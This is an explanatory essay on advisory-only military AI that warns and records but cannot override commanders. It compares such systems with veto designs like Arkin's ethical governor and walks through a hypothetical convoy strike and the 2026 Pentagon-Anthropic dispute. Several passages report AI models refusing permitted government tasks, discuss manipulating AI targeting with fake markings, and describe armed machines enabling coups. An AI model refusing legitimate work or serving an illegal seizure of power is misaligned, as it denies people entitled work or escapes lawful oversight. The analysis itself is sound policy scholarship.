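# Advisory-only military AI: systems that warn and record but cannot override commanders, and how they can be audited

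## What an advisory-only military system may and may not do

Advisory-only military AI is software that helps a commander decide on the use of force and keeps a record of the decision. It may inform, recommend, warn and record, but it may not block, delay or change a human command, or act in the commander's place. It is a type of decision-support system, a program that gathers, ranks or recommends information, targets or courses of action for a human decision-maker. Armed forces use AI for much more than weapons that pick their own targets, though public debate has mostly concerned those weapons. *Responsible by Design* (2025), a report by GC REAIM, an international commission launched by the Dutch government, covers uses well beyond autonomous weapons and treats informed human decisions as a requirement of responsible use.

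People who accept that requirement still disagree about what it implies for the machine. Some think the machine should only advise and record. Others want it to be able to refuse or halt an attack. Still others doubt that a person stays in control just because the software cannot fire weapons itself.

### Four powers

A system used between the sighting of a target and the strike on it can have four powers. It can advise, which means showing a person information such as a location, a ranking or a warning. It can record, which means storing what it received, what it displayed and what people did next. It can block, which means preventing or delaying a use of force that a person has ordered. It can act, which means selecting a target and applying force without a further human order.

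A system can have one of these powers without the others, and older equipment often does. A cockpit voice recorder only records, the cut-out that keeps a naval gun from firing into its own ship only blocks, and a landmine only acts.

An advisory-only system may advise and record, but it may not block or act. The definition also rules out delay, which makes it stricter than it sounds. If a warning box appears over the firing order and the commander must close it before the order goes through, the box blocks the order, even if only for a second. A strictly advisory system shows the warning beside the order and lets the order pass whether or not anyone has read the warning. Designers may well decide that the delay is justified, but they should then describe what they are building as a weak veto.

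| Design | Advise | Record | Block a human order | Select and strike without a further order | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory-only | Yes | Yes | No | No | No strike |
| Veto design | Usually | Usually | Yes | No | No strike |
| Human-supervised autonomous weapon | Optional | Optional | Only by ending its own attack | Yes, while a person can stop it | The weapon strikes |
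| Fully autonomous weapon | Optional | Optional | Only by ending its own attack | Yes, with nobody supervising | The weapon strikes |

The distinction between supervised and other autonomous weapons comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It defines a supervised weapon as one whose operator can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The directive also requires a weapon to break off, or get further input from its operator, when it cannot stay within the limits of time and place that its commander intended. This requirement keeps the weapon within the commander's intention, whereas a veto may stop an attack that the commander fully intends.

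With an advisory-only system, no strike happens until somebody orders one, so a commander who waits too long loses the target. A supervised autonomous weapon strikes unless somebody stops it, so the same delay harms whoever is at the aim point.

Each label depends on how people use a system as well as on what its hardware can do. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an article on the American categories, gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril. The drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator who only supervises. However, Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must approve each strike.

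Software with no data link to any weapon cannot fire one, even if the rules change. If the software has a link that a setting disables, it is advisory-only until someone changes the setting. An inspector would want to know which arrangement a system has, because that change can happen without any visible sign on the commander's screen.

Advisory software may not count as a weapon at all. Directive 3000.09 covers only weapon systems, and Just Security finds it unclear how the Pentagon's categories apply to AI agents that propose courses of action to commanders. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, argues that the software which fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike is a weapon system in its own right. An advisory-only system fuses the feeds and may propose targets, but it leaves the decision to a person, so it is a borderline case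 under that definition.

### Two meanings of "override"

Writers on military AI use "override", which means to set aside another's decision, in two opposite ways. In Directive 3000.09, the human overrides the machine, as when an operator stops a weapon that has begun an attack. In arguments about machines that refuse orders, the machine overrides the human, as when software prevents a strike that a commander has ordered. "The system has an override" can therefore have either meaning.

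An advisory-only system allows the human to override the machine and never the reverse. "Override" is a little misleading here, because the machine has started nothing that the commander must stop. A commander who disagrees with the advice can give the order anyway, whereas an operator overriding an autonomous weapon has to act in time to stop it.

The most important case is the dismissed warning, a machine warning that the commander saw, or that appeared on the commander's screen, but that did not change the decision to go ahead. The term covers both a commander who read the warning, weighed it and judged it mistaken, and one who never took it in. These are very different kinds of conduct, but they can leave the same evidence.

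### Log, audit and incident report

The case for an advisory-only design depends heavily on records of how the system is used. An event log is an automatic, time-stamped record of what the system received, what it advised and what people then did. An audit is an examination of such records against stated rules by someone who did not make the decision. An incident report notifies a higher or outside authority that something may have gone wrong.

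A log requires little more than storage and a clock. An audit requires a person with access to the log, the skill to read it, and a rule to judge its contents by, so a unit can keep perfect logs for years that nobody audits. An incident report requires someone willing or obliged to send it and an authority to receive it. An auditor might find a dismissed warning and note it in a file without telling anyone outside the unit. A pilot or a villager can also report a strike that no system recorded, though investigators will then have less to check the account against.

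Official American texts distinguish an auditable system from an audited one, and reporting an incident from investigating it, at least on paper. Directive 3000.09 requires technologies in weapon systems to be auditable by relevant personnel. This requirement concerns the equipment, and someone still has to carry out the audit. Ney (2020), in a memorandum on the law of war written as General Counsel of the Defense Department, lists the reporting of incidents separately from the reviews and investigations that determine a response, and places a duty on every service member to report potential violations.

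The advisory-only definition does not specify whether the machine itself may send the report. Notifying a higher headquarters does not change any order, so a designer could permit it. However, commanders might feel differently about a system that reports on them than about one that only keeps records.

### The legal minimum

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, places duties on states and people, not machines. The legal effect of a machine's advice therefore depends on how it changes what the people around it know and what options they have.

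Distinction is the duty to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only against combatants and military objectives. Ambulances have their own protection, even when their patients are enemy soldiers. An ambulance can lose that protection if its crew uses it for acts harmful to the enemy, but only after the crew ignores a warning.

Proportionality forbids an attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The test depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, so a bad outcome does not by itself prove a breach.

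The duties to take precautions in attack are the most relevant to a machine warning. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose means and methods to avoid or minimise civilian harm, and they must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target has special protection. Most disputes are about what counts as "feasible", because a staff can check more in a day than in a minute and a half.

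The Department of Defense's *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*, which announced a 2023 revision to the American legal guidance, also describes a duty in cases of doubt to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. A commander who reads that a vehicle "may be" an ambulance therefore needs information indicating that it is a military objective before attacking it, and a lack of proof that it is an ambulance is not enough. How much information is needed is a matter of judgement, and the law sets no percentage to compare with a machine's confidence score.

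Under command responsibility, superiors are answerable for a subordinate's breach if they knew of it, or had information that should have led them to that conclusion, and failed to take feasible measures to prevent or punish it. A commander who orders an unlawful strike is directly responsible for that order, while command responsibility applies to the officers above that commander. An event log showing that a warning appeared on the commander's screen is evidence of what the commander knew, and a log that has reached headquarters may count as information in a superior's possession.

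Finally, soldiers must refuse manifestly unlawful orders. A teaching file of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains that superior orders are no defence to a war crime if the soldier knew, or could reasonably have been expected to know, the circumstances that made the order unlawful. Ney describes the American duty as refusing "clearly illegal orders", and Just Security's *Good Governance Paper No. 21* presents the duty to refuse as the counterpart of the duty to obey lawful orders. The threshold is high, and it depends on the information available to the subordinate. An order to hit a line of enemy trucks does not look unlawful to a soldier who doesn't know that one of them may be an ambulance.

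### A convoy and 90 seconds

The following invented engagement illustrates these distinctions. A battalion commander is watching a road through a surveillance drone's camera. Four vehicles are driving towards a town, and in 90 seconds they will be among houses, where the commander's own orders forbid a strike. An advisory-only system analyses the video and shows the commander its output. A separate operator controls an armed drone and receives the commander's orders but not the system's advice.

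| Time | What the system advised | What people decided or did | What the log recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Recommends a strike on four vehicles as a military supply convoy and starts a 90-second countdown | Nothing yet | Video received, recommendation, software version |
| 12 s | Nothing new | Commander opens the recommendation | Time of opening |
| 31 s | Warns that the third vehicle may be an ambulance (35 per cent confidence, possible red cross under mud on the roof) and suggests a second camera pass lasting 40 seconds | Nothing yet | Warning, image, confidence score, time of display |
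| 38 s | Nothing new | Commander presses "seen", which is optional | Acknowledgement |
| 44 s | Nothing new | Commander asks the intelligence officer aloud about ambulances on the road; the officer knows of none | Nothing, because the system has no microphone |
| 58 s | Nothing new | Commander orders a strike on all four vehicles and leaves the "reason" field empty | Order, commander's identity, empty field |
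| 59 s | Repeats the warning without holding the order | Commander does not respond | Second warning, no acknowledgement |
| 66 s | Nothing new | Operator fires | Weapon release |
| 80 s | Nothing new | Nobody intervenes | Loss of the video link |
| 84 s | Nothing new | The missile hits the convoy | Nothing |

The third vehicle's true identity remains unknown. Whether the decision was lawful depends on what the commander knew, or could feasibly have found out, before the operator fired.

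A second camera pass was the obvious precaution. If the commander had asked for it at 38 seconds, it would have ended at 78, leaving 12 seconds to decide. That looks feasible on the countdown, but less so if the commander needed the same camera to track the convoy or expected trees to hide the road. The "reason" field is empty, so it is unclear whether either applied. An auditor with only the log would find a warning, a press of "seen", 20 seconds without an entry, and an order. The log omits the question to the intelligence officer, which is the only sign that the commander checked anything.

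The operator had no grounds to refuse the order because it arrived without the warning. No higher authority has heard about this yet. The log contains the dismissed warning, but this system sends no notices, and an incident report won't exist until a person writes one.

A veto design would have changed the outcome at 58 seconds by holding the order until a second pass was complete. That pass would have ended at 98 seconds, eight seconds after the convoy reached the houses, so the commander would have lost the target. The delay would have spared the people in the third vehicle if it was an ambulance, but it would have let the supplies through if it was a truck with mud on its roof.

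## The case for advice and a record without a veto

Supporters of military AI that only advises and records accept that some bad strikes will go ahead despite a warning. In the convoy example, they would let the commander fire on the possible ambulance and answer for it afterwards, rather than have a machine block the order. They argue that responsibility requires a human to make the decision, and that nobody has given a machine the authority to overrule an officer. They also expect that mistaken refusals would get soldiers killed, and that enemies would learn how to trigger such refusals.

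These arguments come from officials, judges, soldiers and engineers, most of whom were writing about slightly different subjects, such as autonomous weapons or software contracts. Some apply to machine vetoes better than others.

### A person who answers for the order

In August 2009 Ray Ramos led a US Army Ranger platoon in the Khowst mountains of Afghanistan. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, the platoon's snipers and its machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy movement. Ramos authorised the platoon to engage, but the platoon fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls telling the commander immediately that Ramos had made the decision and was responsible for it.

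Ramos thinks a system that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome that day, but that a machine should only inform such a decision, never make it. The article argues against weapons that fire on their own. Supporters of advisory-only designs apply the same reasoning to refusals, because a machine that forbids a strike has also made the decision.

The legal argument for withholding a veto is that courts and armies can hold only people to account. An army can retrain an officer, remove one from command or put one on trial. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) argues that autonomous weapons obscure command responsibility by dividing the decision among the machine, its developers and its operators. A veto would also divide the decision. If the machine allowed a bad strike, the commander could point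 to its approval. If it refused a strike that would have saved a patrol, no officer would have made the decision that led to the patrol's deaths.

In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, Annett and Giordano (2025), writing from the US National Defense University, propose a similar division of labour, in which "the system performs; the human evaluates." They hold that only human reasoning can assess proportionality, and they accept some delay as a result. However, they also want cutoffs that can end a mission and moral limits built into the software, so they don't rule out every kind of machine block.

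Having a human give the order does not guarantee that the right people are held responsible. *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, points out that many armed forces bring AI in through teams of people and machines, and warns against misplacing responsibility. In the convoy example, the commander answers for the strike, but a second person decided how the software would rank an ambulance warning, and a third decided that the operator would not receive it. An advisory-only design leaves the decision to the commander, but it does not make those other people answerable.

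### Whose limits apply

A machine that refuses orders follows a rule that somebody wrote. That person gains a say over military operations, perhaps without being an elected official or a commissioned officer, and certainly without knowing anything about the particular road or convoy involved. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, a US AI company, clashed over a version of this problem.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In late February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth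 announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier from sensitive defence systems.

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the armed forces. He said the forces' future belonged to the commander-in-chief and the American people, "not unelected tech executives". Under Secretary Emil Michael worried that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and objected that it wanted an "approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said this referred to a meeting at which Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits. A commander with 90 seconds to decide would have little time for such a call.

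Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". He based the limits on the company's knowledge that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and on gaps in surveillance law, which legislators had written before AI changed what surveillance could do. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Neither limit would have ruled out a system like the one in the convoy example, in which a person orders every strike.

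Two courts then reached opposite results under different statutes. In August 2026 District Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. She also found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and could not technically enforce its usage policy. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority noted that restrictions inside Claude had more than once stopped it from performing tasks government users requested (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). It held that the President and the Secretary must decide how to balance the risks. In October Anthropic asked the full court for a rehearing, and Morse thinks it will probably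 get one (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

The two courts' findings about the technology are compatible. A contract term cannot stop a model from answering a request, but a refusal the developer trained into it can, even if the developer no longer has access to the model.

On 5 June, between the designation and these rulings, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It describes an "unbroken chain of command and accountability" that runs from the democratic process through civilian and military leaders to the people who carry out the mission. It defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals", so a program cannot be part of it. It also directs agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or prevent the use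 of an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must terminate contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, though they may grant waivers of up to a year. The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09.

The memorandum also requires "controllability", meaning that people can monitor a system's operation and results and take "corrective action as needed". A system with a veto could meet that definition if the Pentagon wrote and tested the refusal rules itself and kept the power to switch them off, because its officers could then monitor and correct the system as they would any other. The memorandum therefore rules out a supplier's veto but leaves the government free to install its own.

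Nguyen and Horowitz assess the memorandum separately in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, calls human responsibility the right approach to governing military AI and sees more continuity with the Biden administration's policy than change. Nguyen, formerly of the National Security Agency, thinks the supplier clause settles who controls a deployed system, but not whether the laboratory, the executive, the courts or Congress decides what the system may lawfully do.

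The argument from authority is strong against limits set by a private company but weaker against limits set by commanders. A headquarters can already issue a list of buildings that its units must not strike. Software that enforced the list would be carrying out a commissioned officer's orders, and a battalion commander it stopped would have no more right to complain than if a general had given the order directly. Supporters of advisory-only designs therefore need another reason to reject this kind of veto, and they point to the machine's mistakes.

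### Mistaken and provoked refusals

Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Suppose a patrol under fire asks for a strike on the building the shots are coming from, and the software calculates that the building may be a clinic. If the software is advisory, the commander reads the warning, asks the patrol what it can see, and decides, whereas a veto makes the patrol wait until someone gives the software enough evidence to lift the block or switches it off.

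The district court's order describes a mild civilian case. In 2025 the general commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public-health agency. The court found no sign that the agency suspected malice or even negligence, and Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to fix the problem. A patrol under fire can't wait for a fix like that the way a public-health office usually can.

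The harm a veto does depends on how often the software is wrong, and when protected targets are rare, even a fairly accurate system produces mostly false alarms. In an invented example, commanders order 1,000 strikes, and 10 of the targets are protected. The software flags 9 of those 10, but also 50 of the 990 lawful targets, or about 5 per cent. A veto would then stop 59 strikes, 50 of them lawful.

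An advisory system would issue the same 59 warnings but leave the decisions to the commanders. If they called off 6 of the 9 unlawful strikes and 10 of the 50 lawful ones, a veto would prevent 3 more unlawful strikes than advice did, but would also block 40 more lawful ones. If they ignored every warning, a veto would prevent 9 more unlawful strikes and block 50 more lawful ones. The case for advice is therefore strongest when commanders are good at telling true warnings from false ones. It also depends on the value of the lawful strikes that a veto would block, since a strike covering a retreating patrol can't wait for a second look the way an attack on an empty depot can.

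The figures would get worse if an enemy caused false alarms on purpose. An enemy who knows the software halts strikes on ambulances has a reason to paint a red cross on a supply truck, even though misusing the emblem breaches the law of armed conflict. A veto would then stop the strike, while an advisory system would only warn the commander, who could weigh the warning against other information, such as where the truck was loading an hour earlier. Commanders also differ from one another, whereas copies of the same program will tend to make the same mistake about the same picture, so an enemy who found a marking that worked could use it along a whole front.

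Ramos notes that enemies in ground combat camouflage themselves deliberately and that AI compares pixels with learned patterns without understanding the scene. Michael wrote in the Pentagon's case against Anthropic that AI models "are acutely vulnerable to manipulation". Neither was discussing provoked refusals, so the argument that an enemy could provoke them is an inference from known weaknesses, not a report of something an enemy has done. A red cross used to deceive the AI might also deceive the commander, and an enemy could trigger so many false warnings that people stopped reading them. Still, a commander who has been fooled can reconsider when new information arrives, while a veto holds until someone changes or satisfies its rule.

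### An architecture that keeps the decision with people

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, start from the Anthropic dispute and describe how a state could use a company's model without letting the company set the limits. They define decision sovereignty as the state's control over which outputs may inform which actions, how tasks move between models, which version runs, what the system refuses, what it logs, and who gives final approval. In their design, the supplier's model is a replaceable part inside software that the state owns. The table applies their seven-step workflow to the convoy.

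| Step | What happens in the workflow | In the convoy example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data and requests enter through controlled interfaces, with a tag showing their origin | The drone's video arrives with its source and time |
| 2 | One or more models produce structured outputs, not executable commands | A model fills in a form: third vehicle, possible ambulance, 35 per cent, second pass suggested |
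| 3 | State-owned software evaluates confidence, context, restrictions and fallback options | The software may send the video to a second model |
| 4 | Constraint checks determine whether the output is admissible for further consideration | The software tests the recommended strike against a rule on ambulances |
| 5 | Human reviewers inspect the recommendation at checkpoints set by policy | The commander, and perhaps a military lawyer, reads it |
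| 6 | Only authorised people may convert reviewed outputs into operational decisions | The commander orders a strike, a second pass or neither |
| 7 | Full logs support audit, investigation and later correction | The log keeps the model version, the rules triggered, the human interventions and the outcome |

The second step is a large part of what keeps the model advisory. A structured output is a set of labelled fields for a person or another program to read, and a weapon cannot act on it, so even a badly mistaken model can only fill in the fields incorrectly. Wei and Shu also require that authorised staff can reject or override a model's output without disrupting the rest of the process. They consider the phrase "human in the loop" too vague to guarantee any of this.

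The constraint check at step 4 can either advise the commander or block a strike. Suppose the software finds that a recommended strike would break the rule on ambulances. If it sends the commander the recommendation with that finding attached, it is still advising. If it withholds the recommendation, the commander loses some advice but can still order the strike if the order can reach the weapon by another route. But if every order must go through step 6, and step 6 accepts only outputs that have passed step 4, the software has blocked the strike.

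Wei and Shu do not say which of these they intend. They let staff override the model's outputs but give no rule for overriding a constraint check, and their list of what the state should control includes "refusal logic". Their architecture keeps the supplier's model advisory but leaves room for the state's own software to veto its outputs. To make the architecture strictly advisory, a designer would have to let every output through step 4 with a label, or let the commander restore whatever the check removed.

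Filtering can also remove a warning the commander needs. The paper's third step includes "confidence gates", which let an output pass only if the model's confidence in it is high enough. With a threshold of 50 per cent, a gate would discard the 35 per cent warning about the ambulance and leave the recommendation to strike in place. The warning would still be in the log, but the commander would not have seen it.

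Ambiguous or high-consequence cases go automatically to a higher level of review, which could also block an order. If the commander must wait for the answer, the system delays the order and is no longer advisory-only. If communications links are jammed or lost, the answer might never arrive. Wei and Shu present a conceptual design with no experiments, keep its internal methods secret, and leave its performance under degraded communications and enemy deception to future research.

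### What a warning adds when it cannot stop a crime

Suppose the commander in the convoy example knows that the third vehicle is an ambulance and wants to destroy it. The advisory-only system displays its warning, the commander ignores it, and the missile hits. A reader may fairly ask what the system added.

Other people can still refuse, which is part of the answer. The operator in the example never saw the warning, but a designer could have the system show it to the operator too, or to a legal adviser, so that someone with a duty to refuse a manifestly unlawful order knows about it. A clear picture of a red cross and stretchers could make the order manifestly unlawful, though a 35 per cent chance of an ambulance might not.

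The main reply is that a log limits what the commander can later deny. Without one, the commander can tell an investigator that nobody mentioned an ambulance, and the investigator may have little evidence except the memories of people who were busy at the time. A log gives the investigator the warning, the image and the time of display. A commander who expects that might ask for the second camera pass after all. Annett and Giordano come close to this argument when they propose a continuous archive of what the system did and what its operators entered. They write that autonomous actions produce "obligations for human justification", but they do not work out what such an archive would prove.

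It would prove less than the reply suggests, since the commander may dismiss a warning without taking it in. In the example, the commander pressed "seen" at 38 seconds, which is good evidence of noticing the first warning, although people also press buttons out of habit. Nothing shows that the commander noticed the second warning.

The legal effect of a warning also depends on its content. The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, defines knowledge as awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will follow in the ordinary course of events. A commander who read that a vehicle might be an ambulance can hardly deny having been warned of the danger, but can still deny having known that the vehicle was an ambulance. A prosecutor who alleged a deliberate attack on an ambulance would therefore need further evidence. The warning matters more under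 the duty to take precautions, because it gave the commander a reason to check the vehicle and suggested a way to do it in 40 seconds.

False alarms weaken even the evidence that a commander was on notice. In the invented figures above, only 9 of the 59 warnings, or about 15 per cent, were correct. A defence lawyer could use such figures from the log to argue that an experienced commander had learned to discount the warnings. Making the software more sensitive, so that it misses fewer ambulances, will usually also make each warning weaker as evidence.

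The log can also help a commander, fairly or not. If a commander asked for a second pass or typed a reason for going ahead, the log is evidence of care. A commander who received no warning can cite that in their defence, even if the software failed to recognise an ambulance. Commanders who expect warnings to get them into trouble may prefer software that gives fewer of them.

None of this helps the people in the ambulance. A record can protect later victims by deterring commanders or supporting a prosecution, but only if someone with authority reads it. The White House memorandum makes commanders accountable for respecting civil liberties and privacy, but Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) finds that the memorandum creates no dedicated oversight mechanism or reporting requirement to enforce those duties.

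Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national-security users, already keeps a record without a veto. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, its monitoring software assigns risk scores to users' prompts and records them, but it cannot intervene or change what the model does. Anthropic cannot see the scores, so any deterrent effect depends on whether someone in the government looks at them.

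## The case for systems that may refuse or halt

Supporters of a veto design want the machine to stop strikes such as one on an ambulance, because a log may help convict the commander afterward but can't save the people inside. Their proposals differ widely in what the software must do. One has it weigh civilian harm against military need, while another only has it look for a red cross or a similar sign. Most of the proposals let somebody lift the block, so they are closer to advisory-only designs than the word "veto" suggests.

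### Orders that a soldier would refuse

Soldiers have a duty to refuse manifestly unlawful orders. This duty protects civilians only while commanders need people to carry out their orders, and they may need fewer people in future. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, cites the military writer Mick Ryan's picture of a task force in which hundreds of people deploy several thousand robots. If an army replaces soldiers with robots that obey every order, it loses the people who could have refused the unlawful ones.

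Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, ask whether a lethal machine has a responsibility to refuse an unethical order, and answer with "an unequivocal yes". They base this on the soldier's duty to refuse such orders, although nobody can punish a machine for obeying one. They trace responsibility to the people who designed, deployed and commanded the machine. The reason to copy the soldier's duty into software is that a refusal may save the victims, whoever is to blame.

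Two works from 2025 extend the argument beyond the battlefield. In *Law-Following AI*, the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that developers design AI agents to refuse to break certain laws, even when the people they work for order them to. They call an agent that commits crimes on its user's orders an "AI henchman". *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about small groups seizing power illegally. Such groups have needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, but armed machines loyal to one leader could do those people's work without anyone else's agreement.

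Advisory-only software avoids this problem only if a person still fires the weapon. The operator in the convoy example could, in principle, have refused. If an army connected the same software to weapons that execute any order electronically, the commander would need nobody else to carry out an order, even though the software would still count as advisory-only.

Human refusal is not a very reliable safeguard either. Arkin and colleagues based one of their test cases on helicopter footage in which someone instructs a pilot to kill a wounded man. A machine could apply its rule every time, but somebody has to write the rule, and a leader planning a coup would write one that allowed the coup. Even an honest author would struggle to make "obey the lawful government" workable, since both sides in a coup claim to be that government and the courts may take weeks to decide. A rule against firing on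 an unarmed crowd is easier to apply because it doesn't depend on who gives the order.

### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin's robotics laboratory at Georgia Tech worked out in detail how a machine might apply such rules. With US Army funding, the group demonstrated in simulation an "ethical governor", named after the device that limits the speed of a steam engine. The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the parts of the robot that carry it out.

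Programmers first write the rules as constraints. Each constraint has a type (prohibition or obligation), an origin (the laws of war or the rules of engagement), a plain-language description, a switch that makes it active, and a logical formula. For the ban on attacking cultural property, the formula is true when the robot has identified a target near a cultural landmark. Constraints from the laws of war stay in a permanent store, and changing them requires permission from two people. The rules for a particular mission go into a temporary store.

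When the robot proposes an attack, the governor runs four checks:

1. It converts sensor data, maps and mission orders into true-or-false statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone".
2. It tests the active prohibitions. If any of them is true, it suppresses the attack.
3. It tests the obligations. At least one must be true, because the robot may not attack merely because nothing forbids it.
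4. It searches the available weapons and release points for a combination that would destroy the target with the least harm to civilians and buildings. If every combination breaks a prohibition or does too much harm, it suppresses the attack.

If F₁ to Fₘ are the prohibitions and O₁ to Oₙ the obligations, an attack goes ahead only when

identified target AND NOT (F₁ OR … OR Fₘ) AND (O₁ OR … OR Oₙ) AND acceptable harm.

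After suppressing an attack, the robot continues its mission, and the governor reports which constraint blocked the attack so that the robot or a human commander can plan something else.

Arkin's group tested the governor on two simulated drone missions. In the first, enemy fighters had gathered in a cemetery, much like a 2006 news report in which American forces declined to bomb Taliban fighters at a funeral. The governor classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark and suppressed the attack. In the second, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings, though the bomb might still have killed the people in the taxi.

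The taxi example shows how much a programmer would have to decide in advance. The governor looks up acceptable harm in a table with five levels of military necessity and four levels of collateral damage. At necessity level 2, the table allows low damage but not medium damage, while at level 5 it allows even high damage. Arkin's group invented these values for the demonstration. In a fielded system, whoever filled in the table would have decided how much civilian harm an attack on a convoy could justify before anyone had seen the convoy or the taxi. The law of armed conflict provides no such numbers and requires a judgement about the particular attack.

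The simulation also gave the governor correct information about what each object was and where it was. Arkin's group assumed that machines would eventually identify targets accurately enough, and designed the governor to hold fire when confidence in a target falls below a set threshold. In the convoy example, a 35 per cent chance that the third vehicle is an ambulance leaves at most 65 per cent confidence that it is a military truck. With a threshold of 90 per cent, the governor would block the strike and could send the drone for a closer look. This follows the legal presumption in cases of doubt, but such a high threshold would also block strikes on many muddy supply trucks.

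### A veto that two people can lift

Arkin and colleagues paired the governor with a "responsibility advisor", which shows people what they are responsible for and handles any override. Before a mission, the operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of their last training, and chooses a mission that a superior has approved. The operator then confirms each obligation in turn, reads any prohibition that has changed since the training, and types their name to accept responsibility.

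During the mission, the governor sets a variable called "permission to fire", and a human override reverses it. In logical terms this is an exclusive OR:

| Governor's setting | Human action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | None | The weapon cannot fire |
| Hold fire | Override by two people | The weapon can fire |
| Permit fire | None | The weapon can fire |
| Permit fire | Override by one person | The weapon cannot fire |

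In Arkin and colleagues' design, one operator can stop an attack immediately, but releasing an attack the software has forbidden takes coded authorisations from two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior. The software displays every constraint the attack would violate, with an explanation and any relevant expert opinion, and the operator must tick each one. It then notifies higher authorities automatically. Arkin and colleagues also want it to log the override and send a message to military lawyers and "International Authorities". After an override, the software keeps checking the constraints and shows a warning before the weapon can fire.

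At that point the governor acts like an advisory-only system, in that it warns, records, and lets the human order through. Until then, however, it holds the order until two people insist, whereas an advisory-only system lets an order pass unless a person reconsiders. The automatic notice also does more than a log, because it reports the incident without anyone having to decide to send it.

In the convoy example, the hold would probably have amounted to a refusal. The commander gave the order at 58 seconds, and the missile took 18 seconds to arrive, so the operator had to fire by 72 seconds to hit the convoy before it reached the houses. Two people would have had 14 seconds to read the violated constraints, tick them and send their codes. If the enemy had jammed the link to the superior, nobody could have lifted the hold.

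Arkin and colleagues were unsure whether to include an override. They took the case for it from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who allows leaders to break the laws of war only in the face of "imminent catastrophe". But they wrote that it may be wise to leave it out, so that the system can "only err on the side of not firing". This treats not firing as the safe error, which it often is for a robot with nobody to protect.

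Arkin and colleagues tested the advisor in only two scenarios, with an experimenter playing an inexperienced user, and the software displayed the right obligations and prohibitions in both. They left it to later experiments to test whether the displays make people follow the law more closely. According to *Ethical Robots* in Communications of the ACM, it was unclear when, "if ever", the Pentagon intended to use Arkin's system.

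### A weapon that declines only plain mistakes

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, consider Arkin's governor too ambitious. They argue that the more a machine has to reason about proportionality and rules of engagement, the more chances it has to make a fatal error. They propose "minimally-just" AI, which never weighs one harm against another and leaves people to choose the target, as they do now. The weapon aborts if its sensors unexpectedly detect a protected symbol, a protected site or a sign of surrender in the target area.

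Galliott and Scholz give examples of harm done with ordinary weapons, from school shootings to a missile that hits a Red Cross facility. They ask why the sensors that already guide many missiles to their targets could not also recognise a red cross. In the convoy example, the missile's own camera would have had up to 18 seconds to examine the third vehicle from closer range. But if mud still hid the cross, the weapon would have had no reason to abort. Arkin's governor needs enough evidence that a target is legitimate before it allows a strike, while the minimally just weapon needs enough evidence that a target is protected before it refuses one. The minimally just weapon therefore blocks fewer lawful strikes but fails to stop more strikes on ambulances.

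An enemy could also stop this weapon by painting a red cross on a supply truck. Galliott and Scholz reply that wide-area surveillance could find such a conspicuous cross, and that staff could then ask the Red Cross whether the site is genuine. They also have the weapon abort only for *unexpected* signs, so it doesn't abort for a cross that the targeting staff have already concluded is false.

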